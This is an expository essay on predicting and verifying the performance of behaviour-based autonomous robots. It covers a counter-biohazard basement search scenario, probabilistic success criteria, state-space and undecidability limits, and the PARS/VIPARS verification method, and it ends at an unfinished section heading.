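# Predicting the performance of autonomous systems whose behaviour emerges from interaction with their environment

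## What it means to guarantee a robot's performance

An autonomous robot chooses its movements from moment to moment based on what its sensors register, and the people who deploy it need some idea beforehand of whether it will succeed. Suppose a robot must find a container of hazardous material in the basement of a building it can enter only once. The operators have a floor plan and the robot's program, but they cannot rehearse in the building. They would like a performance guarantee, which is a statement, made before deployment, that the robot will meet a condition for success with at least a given probability under stated assumptions.

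The basement comes from a project that Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and Damian Lyons of Fordham University led for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. Their 2012 paper with colleagues, *Getting it Right the First Time*, describes a hypothetical plot to release an altered bird flu virus at a New Year's celebration with about a million people present. Intelligence points to a particular basement but not to a spot within it. The robots must drive up a ramp to a loading dock, pass through a double door and search room by room. The team ran a simplified version in the basement that houses Arkin's laboratory, with a wheeled Pioneer robot and a red container representing the biohazard. Robots were already handling explosives in Iraq and Afghanistan, but with little autonomy. The team argued that mistakes cannot be tolerated with biological, chemical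 and nuclear weapons. Jiang, Arkin and Lyons (2013) likewise argued for guarantees before the mission because failure would be catastrophic.

In *Towards Performance Guarantees For Emergent Behavior* (2004), Lyons and Arkin compared robotics with civil engineering. People built bridges for thousands of years before they had the mathematics to guarantee their performance, and as projects grew more ambitious in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, some failed spectacularly.

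### One program, several paths

The robots in this work run behaviour-based programs, which combine simple responses to what a robot senses instead of following a detailed plan. Three behaviours are enough for a basic search. *Wander* picks a random velocity, drives the robot at that velocity for a fixed time, and then picks a new one. *Move toward* takes over when the camera detects the container. *Avoid* steers the robot away from anything too close, whichever of the other two is active.

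Balch and Arkin (1999), in *Behavior-based Formation Control for Multi-robot Teams*, give the arithmetic for combining such behaviours. Each one produces a vector, an arrow whose direction is the movement it favours and whose length is its strength. The program adds the arrows and scales the result into a command for the motors. The pull toward a goal has a constant strength, 0.8 in their simulations. The push away from an obstacle grows as the robot gets nearer:

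push = G × (L − x) / (L − R), for R < x ≤ L

Here x is the distance to the obstacle's centre, R is the obstacle's radius, L is the distance at which the push begins, and G is the push's maximum strength within that range, which was 1.5 in the simulations. Balch and Arkin set L to 50 metres for robots crossing open fields. For a basement, we can set L to 2 metres and treat the nearest point of a wall as an obstacle of zero radius.

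On a smooth floor, far from any wall, only the pull acts on the robot, so it drives straight to the container. With a wall 1 metre to its right, the push is 1.5 × (2 − 1)/2 = 0.75 to the left and the pull is 0.8 forward, so the robot heads away from the wall at 43 degrees. The push weakens as the gap widens, so the path curves away from the wall and then back toward the container.

A slippery floor also changes the robot's path. Lyons and Arkin modelled a robot with two driven wheels, each of which either grips or slips completely at any instant. Let u₁ and u₂ be 1 when the corresponding wheel grips and 0 when it slips. If both wheels get the same command, and a gripping wheel would roll a distance s in a short interval, the robot advances ½(u₁ + u₂)s and turns through (u₁ − u₂)s/w radians, where w is the distance between the wheels. Suppose s is 5 centimetres and w is 40 centimetres. If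 both wheels grip, the robot moves 5 centimetres straight ahead. If one slips, it advances 2.5 centimetres and turns about 7 degrees. If that single error is not corrected, the robot is 1.25 metres off its line after another 10 metres. When Lyons and Arkin simulated many runs with the same constant command, the end points spread over a wide area.

How much this matters depends on what the robot can sense. When the robot can see the container, *move toward* keeps correcting its heading. A robot that works out its position by counting wheel turns can't correct itself this way, because the count doesn't show whether the wheels slipped. Lyons, Arkin and colleagues pointed out in *Verifying Performance for Autonomous Robot Missions with Uncertainty* (2013) that indoors, without satellite positioning, slippage makes even driving back and forth between two points hard to do accurately.

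The same arithmetic shows that the robot can also get stuck. If a low, wide partition stands across its way, with the container visible over the top, the pull towards the container and the push from the partition act along the same line in opposite directions. They cancel at 0.93 metres from the partition, and the robot halts there, although its program contains no instruction to halt. Balch and Arkin knew of such traps and added a small random movement, of strength 0.1, to shake robots out of them. That may well free a robot from behind a pillar, but behind a wide partition the pull would keep drawing it back.

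The halt, the bowed path and the drift are all examples of *emergent behaviour*, which arises from a system's interaction with its surroundings and is not written out in its program. Anyone with an exact description of the program, the robot and the room could calculate the halt, as in the last paragraph. But nobody has an exact description of a room they have not entered, and a more complex room produces more of these interactions. Some are useful, such as an unplanned detour round a crate, and others ruin the mission.

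Researchers also speak of emergence when many individuals interact. Balch and Arkin recount from studies of animals that a flock keeps together because each member tends both to stay with the group and to keep its distance from its neighbours. That kind of emergence needs a population, but the kind discussed here can arise from a single robot interacting with a wall.

### The loop between robot and surroundings

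Controller, sensors, motors and environment form a *closed loop*, in which each affects the next. The motors move the robot, the movement changes what the sensors register, and the new readings change the next command. Arkin and colleagues note that the robot and environment may also disturb each other physically, as when the robot shoves an obstacle aside, the environment shoves the robot, or a tree knocks a camera out of line. Predicting the robot's performance therefore requires modelling the surroundings as well as the code, which enormously increases the number of situations an analyst has to consider.

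A robot's mission can also involve people. In the basement scenario, the robot navigates and searches on its own. When it confirms that it has found the weapon, it sends the location to an operator and waits for an instruction, such as to withdraw or to neutralise the weapon. The mission is therefore semi-autonomous, and its success depends on the whole team of robots and humans.

*Verification* establishes by analysis that a model of the system meets its criterion, while *validation* compares a prediction with the real system. Engineers, including Arkin and Lyons, sometimes use the words interchangeably, but the difference matters because an error-free analysis can still mispredict the mission if the model's floor has more grip than the real one.

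The criterion may concern safety or liveness, terms that robotics borrowed from software verification. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the robot hitting an obstacle or drawing more power than its safe limit. A robot that stays on the loading dock avoids both. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching the container. The two can conflict, since a faster robot is more likely to finish on time but also more likely to crash.

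A guarantee that a robot will "eventually" find its target is also weaker than it sounds. *Wander* on an open floor is a random walk, and Lyons and Arkin cite the mathematical result that a random walk on an unlimited two-dimensional grid will, with probability one, eventually visit every location. The search is therefore certain to succeed in that idealised setting, but the average wait for any particular location is infinite. An operator with a virus in the basement needs a guarantee that the robot will find it within a set time.

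### What counts as success

A usable performance criterion therefore names a place, a tolerance, a time limit and a probability:

P(|p(t) − B| ≤ d for some t ≤ T) ≥ 0.8

Here p(t) is the robot's position at time t, B is the target's position, d is the distance that counts as close enough, and T is the deadline. If d is 1 metre and T is 60 seconds, the robot must have at least an 80 per cent chance of coming within a metre of the container in the first minute. Criteria for longer missions have the same elements. *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must pass within 0.1 metres of every waypoint on its route and finish in under 100 seconds.

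A guarantee of a robot's performance has to be a probability when its motors, sensors or surroundings are uncertain. *Characterizing Performance Guarantees for Multiagent, Real-Time Systems* (Lyons, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a robot that shuttles between two points. If the motors obey exactly, the sensors never err and the ground is predictable, the robot either always completes its trips on time or never does, so yes or no is a full answer. But if patches of difficult ground are scattered along the way, some runs will be slow, and noise in the motors and sensors makes the robot drift a little further from its marks on each trip. The same program then succeeds on some runs and fails on others.

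One could still get a yes or no by asking about the average, for instance whether the expected time is under a minute. But a robot that always takes 55 seconds has the same average as one that takes 20 seconds half the time and 90 the other half, and the second robot misses a 60-second deadline on half its runs. Lyons and colleagues preferred to report the chance of success, which they interpreted as the fraction of runs that would meet the criterion if the robot ran a very large number of times in this environment. For a mission that will happen only once, those runs are hypothetical, and the outcome can neither refute a guarantee of 0.8 nor do much to confirm it.

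The probability of success also doesn't show how bad the failures are. Two robots may each end up within tolerance 80 per cent of the time, but in the remaining cases one misses by a few centimetres and the other gets stuck halfway. Lyons and colleagues therefore wanted the designer to see the whole spread of predicted end points as well. The required probability need not be 0.8, and they allowed that a designer might reasonably send a robot with a low chance of success if the alternatives are worse.

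A guaranteed probability of success applies to one mission in one environment. A robot with an excellent average record may still be unlikely to succeed in a basement with a wet floor. Military analysts had been computing the "effectiveness" of weapons and space systems since the 1960s because contractors had to specify to customers what a system could do, but they usually averaged over many kinds of mission and setting. Arkin and colleagues instead wanted the probability that a particular program would succeed on a particular robot in a particular building, and they expected it to change with any of the three.

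### From the program to the whole mission

A good program does not help if the battery dies or the radio link drops. To take account of this, Arkin and colleagues adopted an older definition of *mission effectiveness*, the probability of successfully completing an assigned mission, and wrote it as a product:

ME = Pr(U ≤ u_max | S) × Pr(S)

U is how long the mission takes, and u_max is the longest it may take. S is the condition that everything the program depends on keeps working: the robot's hardware and operating software, the communication link, and the human operator. The first factor is the probability that the program finishes in time, given S. Verifying the mission program gives this probability. The second factor is the probability of S. If the parts fail independently of one another, it is the product of their reliabilities.

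Suppose verification gives the program a figure of 0.85, and the reliabilities of the robot, link and operator are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97. Then Pr(S) = 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.90, and ME ≈ 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77. The program meets a threshold of 0.8 on its own, but the mission does not. The designers would have to raise the program's figure to about 0.89 for the mission to reach 0.8. Even a perfect program would leave the mission at 0.90, because ME cannot exceed Pr(S).

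The formula gives no credit for a mission that succeeds despite a fault, such as a brief loss of the link. It also depends on accurate inputs. Arkin and colleagues repeat a warning from a 1980 review by Tillman and colleagues that even the most complete effectiveness models give misleading results when their probabilities are inaccurate.

The assumption of independence needs scrutiny, although multiplying the three reliabilities introduces little error in this example. Given those values, Pr(S) must lie between 0.90 and 0.95 however the failures are related, which keeps mission effectiveness between roughly 0.77 and 0.81. The larger danger is that the three figures, which come from tests elsewhere, all fall together in the basement. Thick concrete weakens the radio signal, and a patchy link adds to the operator's workload, which Arkin and colleagues note affects human reliability. Debris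 that strains the motors can also slow the search, lowering the program's 0.85 as well. If the reliabilities of the robot, the link and the operator each fall to 0.90 in that building, mission effectiveness is about 0.62 even with the program's figure unchanged.

Shared causes of failure matter even more when the planners send a second robot as a backup. If each robot has a 0.77 chance of success and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.95, but it remains 0.77 if whatever stops the first also stops the second.

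## Why checking the program alone is not enough

Software engineers can prove many things about a program without running it, such as that it never divides by zero or that two of its parts never wait for each other forever. Lyons and colleagues found that many studies of robot software covered only properties like these and included no model of the place where the robot would work. The operators of the basement robot could have a flawless proof of this kind and still not know whether the robot will reach the container.

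### The right command and the wrong result

An analyst might prove that a program never commands a velocity that would cause a collision, but the robot can still slide into a wall on a wet floor, roll down a ramp or be pushed by a passer-by. Lyons and colleagues add the example of a bomb-disposal robot. The analyst can prove that the robot cuts the power wire, but whether the bomb explodes depends on the bomb's circuitry, which is not part of the robot's program.

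Some engineers build unstated assumptions about the environment into the property they check. They treat a stalled motor as a collision, for example, and prove that the program responds correctly to a stall. But a thick carpet can also stall a motor, and a robot can hit a light box and push it along without stalling.

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 63 studies from 2007 to 2018 and concluded that researchers had paid limited attention to the physical environment, probably because it is hard to model. Some studies left it out, and others assumed that it was static and that the engineers knew its layout beforehand, which is unrealistic when the robot's job is to map the building.

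Engineers must also decide what to check for. Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, quotes a complaint that systems with emergent behaviour amount to a specification reading "surprise me". He points out that a requirement to "eventually" achieve a goal can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, if a bridge is closed, no program can deliver the packages on the far side, so an analyst who requires eventual delivery will reject a good program.

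### How the surroundings multiply the states

A system's state is the values of all its variables at one instant, and its *state space* is the set of all possible combinations of those values. An exhaustive check has to cover every combination the system can reach. Lyons and Arkin illustrated the size of this task using a robot controller with three states and a patch of ground that also has three. If the two change independently, the combined system has 3 × 3 = 9 states. Another three-state element in the environment makes 27, and twenty such elements in all would make about 3.5 billion. Events that involve both robot and ground reduce the count, because they force the two to change together, but Lyons and Arkin expected few of these.

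A modest robot model might divide a room into 100 × 100 positions and allow 36 headings and 10 battery levels, which gives 3.6 million states. A computer can list those easily, but two such robots have about 1.3 × 10¹³ joint states, which would fill 13 terabytes at one byte each. Clutter also increases the number of states. If each of 20 crates may or may not be in the room, a single robot and its surroundings have about 3.8 × 10¹² states.

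Most of these combinations are of no interest. In Lyons and Arkin's wheel-slip model, the part that issues commands has 2 states, the robot's base has 20 and its position has 4, so combining them fully gives 160 states. They analysed each part separately up to the point where it exchanges information with another, and needed only 2 + 20 + 4 = 26 states. This idea underlies their later process-algebra method. But the saving depends on how the parts interact. For a wandering robot, they had to analyse the base twice, once before the first command and once after it, which required 17 states instead of 11.

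Lyons and colleagues describe a tool by Kiekbusch and colleagues that automatically translates behaviour-based programs for checking. Because of the number of states, the tool could verify whether the obstacle-avoidance behaviour was active but not how the robot moved in response to the obstacle.

### Continuous motion and badly timed events

A grid of positions simplifies the movement of a real robot, which is continuous. Suppose the cells are 10 centimetres wide and a pillar occupies part of one. One robot might pass through that cell and clear the pillar by 3 centimetres, while another clips it. Marking the cell as blocked raises a false alarm for the first robot, but marking it as free misses the second robot's collision. Smaller cells reduce the error but bring back the problem of too many positions to check, because halving the cell width quadruples the positions for one robot and multiplies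 the joint positions of two robots by sixteen.

Timing is also a problem. A robot that moves at half a metre per second and reads its sensors five times a second travels 10 centimetres between readings, and a door can start to swing at any moment in between. The analyst therefore has to consider which events happen, when, and in what order.

The problem gets harder when machines must also exchange messages. *Multiparty Motion Coordination* (Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey, 2020) considers a cart that shuttles between two robot arms. If the cart signals its arrival while an arm is making a movement it cannot interrupt, the cart has to wait while everything else in the workshop keeps moving. An earlier method by Majumdar and colleagues avoided this by making every machine stop and synchronise at each tick of a common clock. The 2020 method needs no common clock and can prove that the machines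 neither collide nor wait for messages that never come. However, it allows at most one uninterruptible movement at a time, which Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge rules out complex manoeuvres, and it considerably simplifies sensing and the surroundings.

### When the robot's position is uncertain

So far the analyst has had to track only the robot's position. But a robot acts on its sensor readings, and these may be wrong. Luckcuck and colleagues list blind spots, interference between sensors, and worn or damaged parts among the causes of error. Two identical robots on the same spot can act differently because their sensors registered different things on the way there.

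To predict what the robot will do, the analyst must also keep track of what it could have inferred. If it may be in any of ten rooms, the rooms its readings have not ruled out could form any of 1,023 sets. For the model with 3.6 million states, the number of such sets has more than a million digits. These sets do not record how likely each room is. If the readings make room 3 almost certain and room 4 barely possible, the set is the same as if the two rooms were equally likely. The sensible next move may differ between these cases, but including probabilities to distinguish them makes the number of cases infinite.

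Probabilities let the analyst represent a slippery floor or an unreliable camera. But Luckcuck and colleagues note that the analyst has to put each possible behaviour of the surroundings into the model along with its probability, so the model still omits any situation that nobody foresaw.

### Questions that no procedure can always answer

More computing power would help with large state spaces, but there are questions that no computer can answer in every case. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if a single procedure gives the right answer in every case in finite time. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that the *halting problem*, whether a given program will ever stop, is undecidable.

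No procedure can always tell whether a program stops on a given input. If such a procedure H existed, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D would then do the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

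This carries over to robots because some mathematical models of robots can carry out any computation. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows how this works when the controller is a neural network. The proof starts from a very simple computer with two counters. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or jumps to another line if a counter is at zero. The halting problem is undecidable even for these machines.

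The state of such a machine consists of three numbers, the current line and the values of the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a network that takes these numbers and outputs their values after the next step. The controlled system feeds this output back to the network as its next input, so the loop runs the machine one step at a time and reaches the final line only if the machine stops. A procedure that could always predict whether such a loop reaches its target would therefore solve the halting problem. The repetition makes the problem undecidable, since the corresponding question about a single pass through the network is decidable, although it can take a long time to answer.

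Similar results hold for *hybrid automata*, models that switch between a finite number of modes and let quantities change continuously within each mode. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 with it in the other. If the only continuous quantities are clocks, and the model compares and resets them in simple ways, an analyst can always determine whether the system can reach a given state. Adding a single stopwatch, which can pause and resume, makes the question undecidable. Even a robot that either drives at a fixed speed or stands still contains a stopwatch, because the distance it has travelled grows at a constant rate while it drives and stays the same while it stands still.

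Henzinger and colleagues also found two restrictions that together restore decidability for models like the tank, in which each rate of change stays within fixed limits. The model must give a quantity a new value whenever the limits on its rate of change change, and it must never compare two quantities that have different limits. The first restriction suits robots badly because when a robot switches from *wander* to *avoid*, its velocity changes but its position continues from where it was.

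According to *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011), a time limit makes the question decidable for these models if no quantity ever decreases. Distance travelled meets that condition, but a robot's coordinates do not, because the robot can drive back the way it came. When quantities can both rise and fall, the question remains undecidable even with a time limit, partly because the model does not limit how many times the system can switch modes within a second.

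Planning under uncertainty has its own undecidable questions. The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which each action changes a hidden state with known probabilities and the robot receives only a signal about the result. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) explains that no procedure can always compute, even approximately, the highest probability of reaching the target that any plan can achieve. This is true even if plans are limited to a finite amount of memory.

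Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, trace the difficulty to information that the robot loses and never recovers. They showed that some questions about whether a plan can succeed with certainty become decidable if the robot is sure to learn its exact state again and again, as when a system resets from time to time and the robot can observe the reset. Asadi and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every state the robot visits has some chance of being revealed immediately. Under that assumption, the best probability of success can be approximated to any accuracy, in a time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the model. Decidable questions can still be impractical to answer. In an example from Belly and colleagues with n + 2 states, the robot may have to wait 2ⁿ − 1 steps before it has any chance of learning where it is. With 32 states, that is about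 a billion steps.

These undecidability results rule out a procedure that works for every system of a certain kind, but an analyst may still be able to settle a particular case exactly. Lyons and colleagues therefore go further than the results support when they infer that formal verification can at best approximate a robot's performance. The POMDP results are also about finding the best plan with no time limit, whereas the operators in the basement already have a program and a deadline.

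Suppose the model has finitely many states, the program has finite memory, and the robot issues ten commands a second. A 60-second mission then has 600 steps. Starting from the initial state, the analyst can calculate the probability of each state after one step, then after two, and so on to 600. This calculation always finishes in principle. The practical obstacles are the number of states and the accuracy of the model.

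Schilling and Zimmermann show that for some controlled systems, a step-by-step search with no limit on the number of steps will eventually find any state the system can reach. Such a search will find a collision if the robot can have one, but if the robot is safe, the search may run forever without confirming it.

### Verifying what the robot believes

One response to these difficulties is to leave the physical world out of the proof. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, divide a robot's software into a control system, which handles movement, and a decision-maker, which works with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is an entry in the program's store of information, such as "the human is in this square". They prove that the decision-maker never chooses an option it believes to be bad, rather than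 proving that nothing bad ever happens.

Dennis and colleagues' simplest example is a robot that searches a collapsed building, represented by a three-by-three grid, for a buried person. The robot picks a square it has not checked, moves there and consults its sensors, repeating this until it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. To verify the program, they used a model checker, a tool that explores all of a program's possible runs. Whenever the program asked for sensor readings, the tool tried both possibilities, that the robot saw a person and that it did not, so the analysis needed no assumption about which readings would come.

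They proved, among other things, that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees the human, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

Neither result is about an actual person in actual rubble. To get from beliefs to the world, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

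- The robot believes it sees the human if, and only if, the two are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square if, and only if, it really is there.
- The human stays in one square of the grid.

It follows that the robot will find the human. If it never believed it saw anyone, it would come to believe that it had visited all nine squares. Since its motors work, it really would have visited them all, including the human's, and its working sensors would have let it see the human there, which is a contradiction. The argument fails if the human can move, because a person could crawl from an unchecked square into one the robot has already crossed off.

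Adding a second robot to lift the rubble also requires assuming that every message from the searcher arrives. Dennis and colleagues proved that once the lifter believes it knows where the person is, it will form the intention to free them, unless it already believes they are free. They could not prove that it will ever free the person, because it keeps working until its sensors report a clear space, and the rubble might never clear.

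One advantage of this approach is that the tool checks the decision-making program itself, whereas many other methods require someone to rewrite the program in a special language, which may introduce errors. Regulators may well ask whether a pilotless aircraft would make the same decision as a human pilot who had the same information, and the tool can also address that question.

Lyons and colleagues object that a robot's beliefs may not match what happens. Dennis and colleagues reply that nobody can fully verify a robot together with the real world. They argue that any proof about the world depends on assumptions, and that a detailed model of the surroundings hides those assumptions where users may never notice them. They prefer to state the assumptions openly, and they say that their guarantees cover the robot's decisions, not their effects.

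The reply is right that proofs rest on assumptions, since Lyons and Arkin's model of wheel slip is one too. But accepting it also means conceding that a proof about beliefs does not guarantee performance. The assumptions in the search example are all-or-nothing, so the sensors must be right every time. If they are right 95 per cent of the time, the assumption is false and the proof gives no probability of finding the human.

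A simple model of the sensors gives an estimate of how often the robot succeeds. Suppose the robot takes one reading in each square, the errors are independent, and the human is equally likely to be in any of the nine squares. If the human is in the k-th square that the robot visits, the robot succeeds only if its first k readings are all correct, which has probability 0.95ᵏ. The average over the nine squares is about 0.78. In the other 22 per cent of searches, the robot either raises a false alarm in an empty square or passes over the human and concludes that the area is empty. These failures all still satisfy the property that Dennis and colleagues proved, because the robot leaves believing either that it has found the human or that nobody is there.

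Probabilistic model checking and the process-algebra method both include error rates like this in the analysis. The rates are also assumptions and can prove wrong in use, but they let the operators compare the predicted probability of success with the one required. The search robot's probability is 0.78, just short of a required 0.8. With sensors that are right 99 per cent of the time, the same program would succeed in about 95 per cent of searches.

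## Calculating the chance of success from a model of robot and environment

The search robot's figure of 0.78 came from multiplying a single error rate over nine squares. A robot driving through a real building makes errors in movement as well as sensing, and it can be anywhere on the floor, so its chance of success is harder to calculate. In *Performance Verification for Behavior-Based Robot Missions*, Lyons, Jiang and colleagues describe a method that avoids listing the combined states of robot and environment. Their verifier, VIPARS, converts the robot's program and environment into equations and calculates how uncertainty passes through them from one moment to the next.

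### From a drawing to a prediction

The designer draws the mission as a state machine in MissionLab, a graphical toolkit from Georgia Tech for programming behaviour-based robots. Circles represent behaviours, and rectangles represent triggers, the sensor conditions that make the robot switch between behaviours. In the basement search, one trigger switches the robot from *wander* to *move toward*, and another stops it once it is close enough to the container.

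The designer also chooses a robot, its sensors and a type of environment from a library of models, and sets a performance criterion. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a Pioneer robot with sonar and a gyroscope in a moderately cluttered warehouse.

VIPARS returns a yes or no and the predicted spread of the robot's final positions. If the answer is no, the designer changes something and tries again. In *A Software Tool for the Design of Critical Robot Missions*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2013) give the example of a floor with patches of oil, where the designer might switch to a robot with better traction. They also wanted the tool to show which component worsened the prediction most, but it did not yet do so.

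### Writing the mission as loops

The drawing is too coarse to analyse directly, because a single circle can stand for hundreds of sensor readings and motor commands. The verifier works from a more detailed version in PARS (Process Algebra for Robot Schemas), a notation for processes that run in sequence or in parallel and exchange messages. *Designing Autonomous Robot Missions with Performance Guarantees* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2012) presents PARS as its principal tool. *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions* (O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues) describes software that translates MissionLab programs into PARS, so designers don't need to learn the notation.

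PARS combines processes in three ways:

- P ; Q runs P and then, if P succeeds, runs Q.
- P | Q runs both at once and finishes when both have finished.
- P # Q runs both at once and finishes as soon as either one does.

The semicolon also expresses decisions. A test such as "the robot is not yet at the goal" is a process that succeeds if the statement is true and fails otherwise, in which case nothing after it in the sequence runs.

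A small mission shows how this works. A robot has to drive 10 metres in a straight line at 1 metre per second, working out its position by counting wheel turns. Let r be the distance it has really travelled and q the distance according to its wheels. The program and the robot can then be written as two loops:

MoveTo = In(q) ; NotEqual(q, 10) ; Out(v) ; MoveTo

Robot(r, q) = Out(q) ; In(v) ; Delay(1) ; Robot(r + v + e, q + v)

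*MoveTo* is the program. It receives the wheel count, checks that the count is not yet 10, sends a velocity v and repeats. *Robot* models the machine on its floor. It sends the wheel count q, receives v, waits one second and repeats with new values. The random error e, which changes each second, represents wheel slip, so it affects r but not q. The robot model that Lyons and colleagues used in 2013 also keeps these two positions separate, and it adds noise to the position reports.

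VIPARS requires every process to be tail-recursive, meaning that it does some work and then calls itself again. This does not limit what a program can compute, because standard methods can rewrite other kinds of repetition as tail recursion.

### Merging the loops

The two loops run at the same time and each depends on the other, so analysing either one alone would not give the robot's position. The SysGen algorithm looks for one repeating unit that contains both loops, instead of checking every combination of their states. Lyons and Arkin's team call this unit the *system period*.

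SysGen reduces each loop to the messages it sends and receives. It then pairs each sending operation with the receiving operation at the other end of the channel. If one loop has used all its messages and another still needs more from it, SysGen adds a second pass of the first loop and continues until every message is paired.

In the 10-metre mission, each loop runs once per system period. The robot reports its wheel count, the program checks it and sends a velocity, and the robot moves for a second. If a program took two laser readings before each command, and the laser's loop sent one reading per pass, the system period would contain one pass of the program's loop and two of the laser's. The arithmetic is similar to scheduling, where tasks that repeat every 4 and every 6 seconds line up again every 12 seconds.

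Some sets of loops have no system period. In PARS, a message passes only when both the sender and the receiver are ready. For example, a faulty program might send two velocities for every wheel count it receives, while the robot it is connected to accepts only one velocity per report. After the first exchange, the program tries to send its second velocity while the robot tries to send its next report. Neither is ready to receive, so both wait forever. SysGen detects such a deadlock, and it also stops if the pairing keeps returning to a combination it has already tried. VIPARS then has no repeating unit to analyse, but the designer has learned that something is wrong with the mission or the model.

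The next algorithm, FloGen, turns the system period into a *flow function*, which gives the value of every variable after one repetition in terms of the values before it. The difficulty is that some values arrive by message. The robot's new position depends on v, which comes from the program, so FloGen follows the channel back to *MoveTo* and finds that v depends on the wheel count. The wheel count came from *Robot*, so FloGen follows that channel too and reaches q. After these substitutions, no messages remain:

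r′ = r + v(q) + e

q′ = q + v(q)

Here v(q) is 1 as long as q is less than 10. Applying the function n times gives the robot's position after n seconds.

This step avoids most of the work. Ten loops with four messages each contain 40 sending and receiving operations, which SysGen can match in 20 pairs. If each loop had just four states, there would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of states. The reduction depends on the models following a rule that when a message is ready to be sent, either only one partner is ready for it or the choice of partner makes no difference. Without this rule, SysGen would have to try the alternatives in turn and backtrack from those that led to deadlock, and the number of attempts could grow exponentially.

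VIPARS must also connect the flow function to the criterion. The designer's criterion becomes a small PARS process, such as "a delay, then the robot at position p", with conditions on the values. For example, the delay must be at most 60 seconds and p must be within 1 metre of the container. VIPARS hides every part of the system period that isn't in the criterion and checks that the rest has the same structure as the criterion. A process algebra is good at describing what happens but has no simple way to forbid something, so VIPARS expresses prohibitions as conditions on values, such as a minimum distance between two robots.

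### Carrying probabilities forward

Because e is random, r has a range of possible values after each second. VIPARS treats the flow function as a *dynamic Bayesian network*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which depend on which, and in a dynamic one the same arrows repeat from each time step to the next. The verifier begins with a probability distribution for the robot's starting position and calculates the distribution after each repetition in turn. It stops when the probability of meeting the criterion passes the required level or when time runs out.

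Engineers usually use such networks for filtering, in which each new measurement corrects the last prediction. Lyons and colleagues also call their calculation filtering, but it uses no measurements because the robot has not run yet. At each step, VIPARS only calculates how much of the predicted distribution meets the criterion.

Each repetition adds a random error to an uncertain position. Lyons and colleagues calculate the resulting distribution by *convolution*, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. Convolution is simple for Gaussian distributions (bell curves) because the means add, and so do the variances (the squares of the standard deviations).

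If e has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in the 10-metre mission, its variance is 0.01. After ten steps, the position has a mean of 10 metres and a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. The robot then has a probability of 0.89 of ending within 0.5 metres of the goal, which is above a threshold of 0.8. On a more slippery floor that doubles the standard deviation of e to 0.2 metres, the final standard deviation is 0.63 metres and the probability falls to 0.57, which is below the threshold.

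This calculation used a Gaussian instead of a list of positions. On a two-dimensional floor, a Gaussian needs five numbers, two for its centre and three for its spread and tilt, and it gives a probability density at every point in the room. The 100 × 100 grid described earlier would need a probability for each of its 10,000 cells.

The predicted distribution can also help to explain a failure. If a programming error makes the robot stop 40 centimetres short on the original floor, the probability of success is 0.62, close to the 0.57 for the slippery floor, and both versions get a "no". But the programming error produces a narrow distribution in the wrong place, while the slippery floor produces one that is in the right place but too wide. The designer should correct the program in the first case and look for a better robot in the second.

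All these figures assume that the errors in different seconds are independent, so they partly cancel. A slightly flat tyre, however, would cause an error in the same direction every second. If one random error, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 metres, were repeated every second of the run, the final standard deviation would be 1 metre and the probability of success 0.38. Measurements of one-second movements would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring the robot over longer distances too, as Lyons and colleagues did when they calibrated their robots.

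### Counting each success only once

Many criteria are met if the robot comes close enough to its goal at any time before the deadline, wherever it ends up. For these, VIPARS adds up the probability of success at each step. Lyons and colleagues plot this running total against time. The total rises as the robot approaches the goal, and the mission passes if it exceeds 80 per cent before the deadline.

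Adding the probabilities is correct only if no run is counted twice. After nine seconds, the robot in the example should be at 9 metres, but there is a 0.048 chance that it has slid far enough forward to be within half a metre of the goal. After ten seconds, the chance of being within tolerance is 0.886. The sum is 0.93, but in about 1 per cent of runs the robot is within tolerance at both moments, so the correct figure is 0.92.

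The error is small here because the robot moves a metre between steps. But a robot parked at its goal stays within tolerance, so each extra second of calculation would count it again. With one more second, the total for the 10-metre mission would be 1.82, which can't be a probability.

To count only first arrivals, the verifier should remove the share of the distribution that has met the criterion after each step and carry the rest forward. The example then gets about 0.05 from the ninth step and 0.88 from the tenth, for the correct total of 0.92. A loop that ends when the robot arrives could do this automatically, but *MoveTo* ends when the wheel count reaches 10, which may not be when the robot arrives. The general formula behind VIPARS adds the terms without explicitly removing earlier arrivals, so its total is exact only when no run can succeed at two different steps.

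A similar problem affects safety criteria. VIPARS can check whether two robots have at least a 0.8 chance of being a safe distance apart at every moment of the mission. Meeting this criterion does not guarantee a 0.8 chance that the whole mission is safe. Suppose the robots have a 0.2 chance of being too close at each of five moments. If no run has them too close at more than one of these moments, then every run has them too close at one, and the chance of a safe mission is zero even though the criterion is met.

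### Walls and corners

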